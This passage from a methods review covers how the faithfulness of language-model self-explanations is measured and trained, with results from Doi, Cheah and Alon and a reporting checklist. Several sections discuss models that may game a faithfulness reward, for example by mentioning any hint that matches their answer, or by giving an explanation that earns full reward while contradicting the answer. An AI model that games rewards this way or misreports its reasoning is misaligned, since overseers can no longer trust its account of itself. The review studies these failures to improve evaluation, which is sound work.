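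Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because similar methods can share a fault. On BERT, Bastings and colleagues found that gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline identified planted tokens with identical precision in all nine settings, between 0.29 and 0.59. Two methods can therefore agree and both miss the planted tokens about half the time. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also shows that developers can deliberately control how much explanation methods disagree when they train a model. A model trained for agreement may be simpler to explain, but the agreement alone wouldn't prove it.

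### Training on explanations built from attributions

Any measure that a computer can calculate can be used as a training target. If a model scores higher after training on it, the model's explanations may have become more accurate, or the model may have learned what the test rewards.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained two versions of Tulu 2, a chat model built on Llama 2. They found the word in each text that mattered most to the model's answer by occlusion, replacing words with a redaction mark. They then trained the model to name that word, to redact it, or to replace it with a word that would change the answer. They tested the models with the self-consistency check described earlier.

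Scores rose in 15 of 18 comparisons. On short posts with a positive or negative sentiment, the share of named words that changed the answer when redacted rose from 12% to 30% for the smaller model and from 14% to 26% for the larger. Training on the correct labels alone barely changed these two scores.

The trained model's score of 30% was close to the maximum, which is low because often no single word can change the answer. The explanations that Doi and colleagues constructed for the smaller model scored 34% on a sample of the training texts, and with two possible labels, no other choice of a single word could have scored higher.

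Training on one kind of explanation also improved the others. For example, a model trained to name words got better at editing texts to reverse its answer. This is evidence that the model learned more than a format. But all three kinds depend on finding the word whose removal matters, and the researchers built the training data the same way. The study doesn't show whether the model would mention an influence that removing words can't reveal.

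Two further tests would help. One is to train a copy of the model on words that affected a different model's answers. If the copy's score rises just as much, the training taught it which words usually affect models' answers, not which ones affect its own. The other is to plant a rule in the model after the training and ask it for an explanation in ordinary prose.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* describes a related attempt using preference training, with preferences drawn from attributions instead of annotators. This brought the model's explanations closer to its decisions than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did. Here too, the training data and the measure of success both rely on attributions, so the planted rule would be a useful check.

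### Rewarding mentions of what changed the answer

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn a reward more likely. They inserted a random word or a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They rewarded the model if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer, or omitted one that had not. They then measured phi, the correlation between mentions and changed answers.

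| Model and insertion | Training tasks, before | Training tasks, after | Held-out tasks, before | Held-out tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen 3 8B, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hints | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen 3 8B, hints | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

The columns for training tasks use new questions from the same two datasets, and the held-out tasks come from two other datasets. The main results are the rises to 0.664 and 0.691, both for hints. With random words, the models improved on the training tasks but hardly at all on the held-out tasks, where the margin of error was about 0.07.

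A model could earn most of the reward for hints by mentioning the hint whenever the answer it names matches the model's own. The model has already answered when it writes the explanation, so it can follow this rule without knowing how it reached the answer. The rule would also work on new datasets, which may be why hints transferred better than random words.

A model may have learned to detect when a hint influenced its answer, or it may follow a matching rule and mention any hint that agrees with its answer. To distinguish these, an evaluator could give hints on questions where the model already chooses the hinted answer without help, so that the hint matches the answer but did not change it. A model that detects influence should usually leave the hint out, while one that follows the matching rule will mention it. The evaluator could also calculate phi for the matching rule and report it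 as a baseline.

Cheah and colleagues looked for signs that the models were gaming the reward. They found no significant increase in copying from the prompt, but the explanations did get shorter, which lowers the risk of mentioning something irrelevant. Like phi, the reward does not account for what an explanation says about the inserted word. In one example, a person is in a hurry to give directions, and inserting "tutorially" changes the model's answer to one about making sure the directions are accurate. The trained model explains that the person would not worry about the directions being accurate or "organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earns the full reward even though it contradicts the answer and dismisses the word that changed it.

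The labels marking which insertions mattered came from the models' answers before training. Cheah and colleagues say in one place that the final scores are based on the trained model's answers and in another that they are based on the old ones. If the scores are based on the old answers, a high score shows only that the explanations mention what influenced the model before training.

These phi values are also hard to compare with those of untrained models in other studies, because phi depends on how often insertions change the answer. The researchers balanced the data so that half the insertions changed the answer. At the 1.4% rate mentioned earlier, explanations with a phi of 0.66 here could have a phi of only about 0.20.

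The evidence for transfer between the two kinds of insertion is unclear. Cheah and colleagues write that Llama reached 0.178 on hints after training on random words, but their table lists 0.057 for that direction and 0.178 for the reverse. In a separate experiment, they trained the models to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models got better at this on familiar tasks but still left the influences out of their explanations.

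### Steering the explanation without training

Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026), in *Faithful Serum*, describe a method that needs no training. They compute an attribution for the model's answer and use it to adjust the model's attention while it writes the explanation, so that the explanation draws more on the words with high attribution scores. They measure faithfulness with counterfactuals and report significant improvements across several models, benchmarks and prompts.

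Since the method doesn't change the weights, the model can't have learned the test, but it also hasn't become better at reporting its own reasons. The method puts an outside attribution into prose and will presumably repeat the attribution's mistakes. An evaluator could check this by supplying a deliberately wrong attribution. If the model cites the wrong words just as fluently in explaining its answer, readers should trust the explanation only as far as they trust the attribution.

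### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. It is based on five choices that such studies often leave unstated: what it means for a word to be absent, which baseline the method compares the input with, which path it follows between the two, how it generates damaged copies of the input, and how it passes credit back through the network. Not every method involves all five. The results on BERT suggest adding a sixth choice, which is how the method turns a list of numbers into one score per word.

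The checklist covers attributions, not self-explanations or counterfactuals. Anyone evaluating a chat model should also report the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, date of access, and any fine-tuning or quantization |
| Input | The full system and user prompts, the chat template, and any words that start the model's answer for it |
| Sampling | Temperature, length limit, and whether each session was new |
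| Sample | Number of inputs, prompt wordings and runs, and how the evaluator chose them |
| Refusals | How many occurred before and after the input changed, and how the score counts them |
| Exclusions | How many cases each rule removed, separately for each method or model |
| Baselines | The score of a random explanation of the same size, and the highest score possible |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval, and which sources of variation it includes |

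Evaluations should report the number of excluded explanations separately, because excluding them can change the comparison. Doi and colleagues scored only explanations that followed the requested format, usually with exactly one word. If training makes a model follow the format more often, the scores before and after training cover different texts. Doi and colleagues report how many cases remained, so readers can check for this.

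The last row needs the most care. Cheah and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling about 2,000 examples, so the intervals show how much the score might change with other questions, but not with another training run or a differently worded prompt.

Suppose an evaluator compares two explanation methods on 500 inputs, and method A beats method B by 0.04 with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.06. The evaluator then repeats the comparison with four other wordings of the same task prompt (all the numbers are invented):

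| Prompt wording | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

The original result was correct for the first wording, but method B does better with two of the others. The differences between the two methods' scores have a standard deviation of 0.058, so the 95% interval for the average difference runs from about −0.06 to 0.08. The interval should be calculated from these differences rather than from each method's scores, because the choice of wording would have mattered much less if both methods' scores had risen and fallen together. With this much variation, the evaluator would need about eleven wordings to estimate the average difference to within 0.04.
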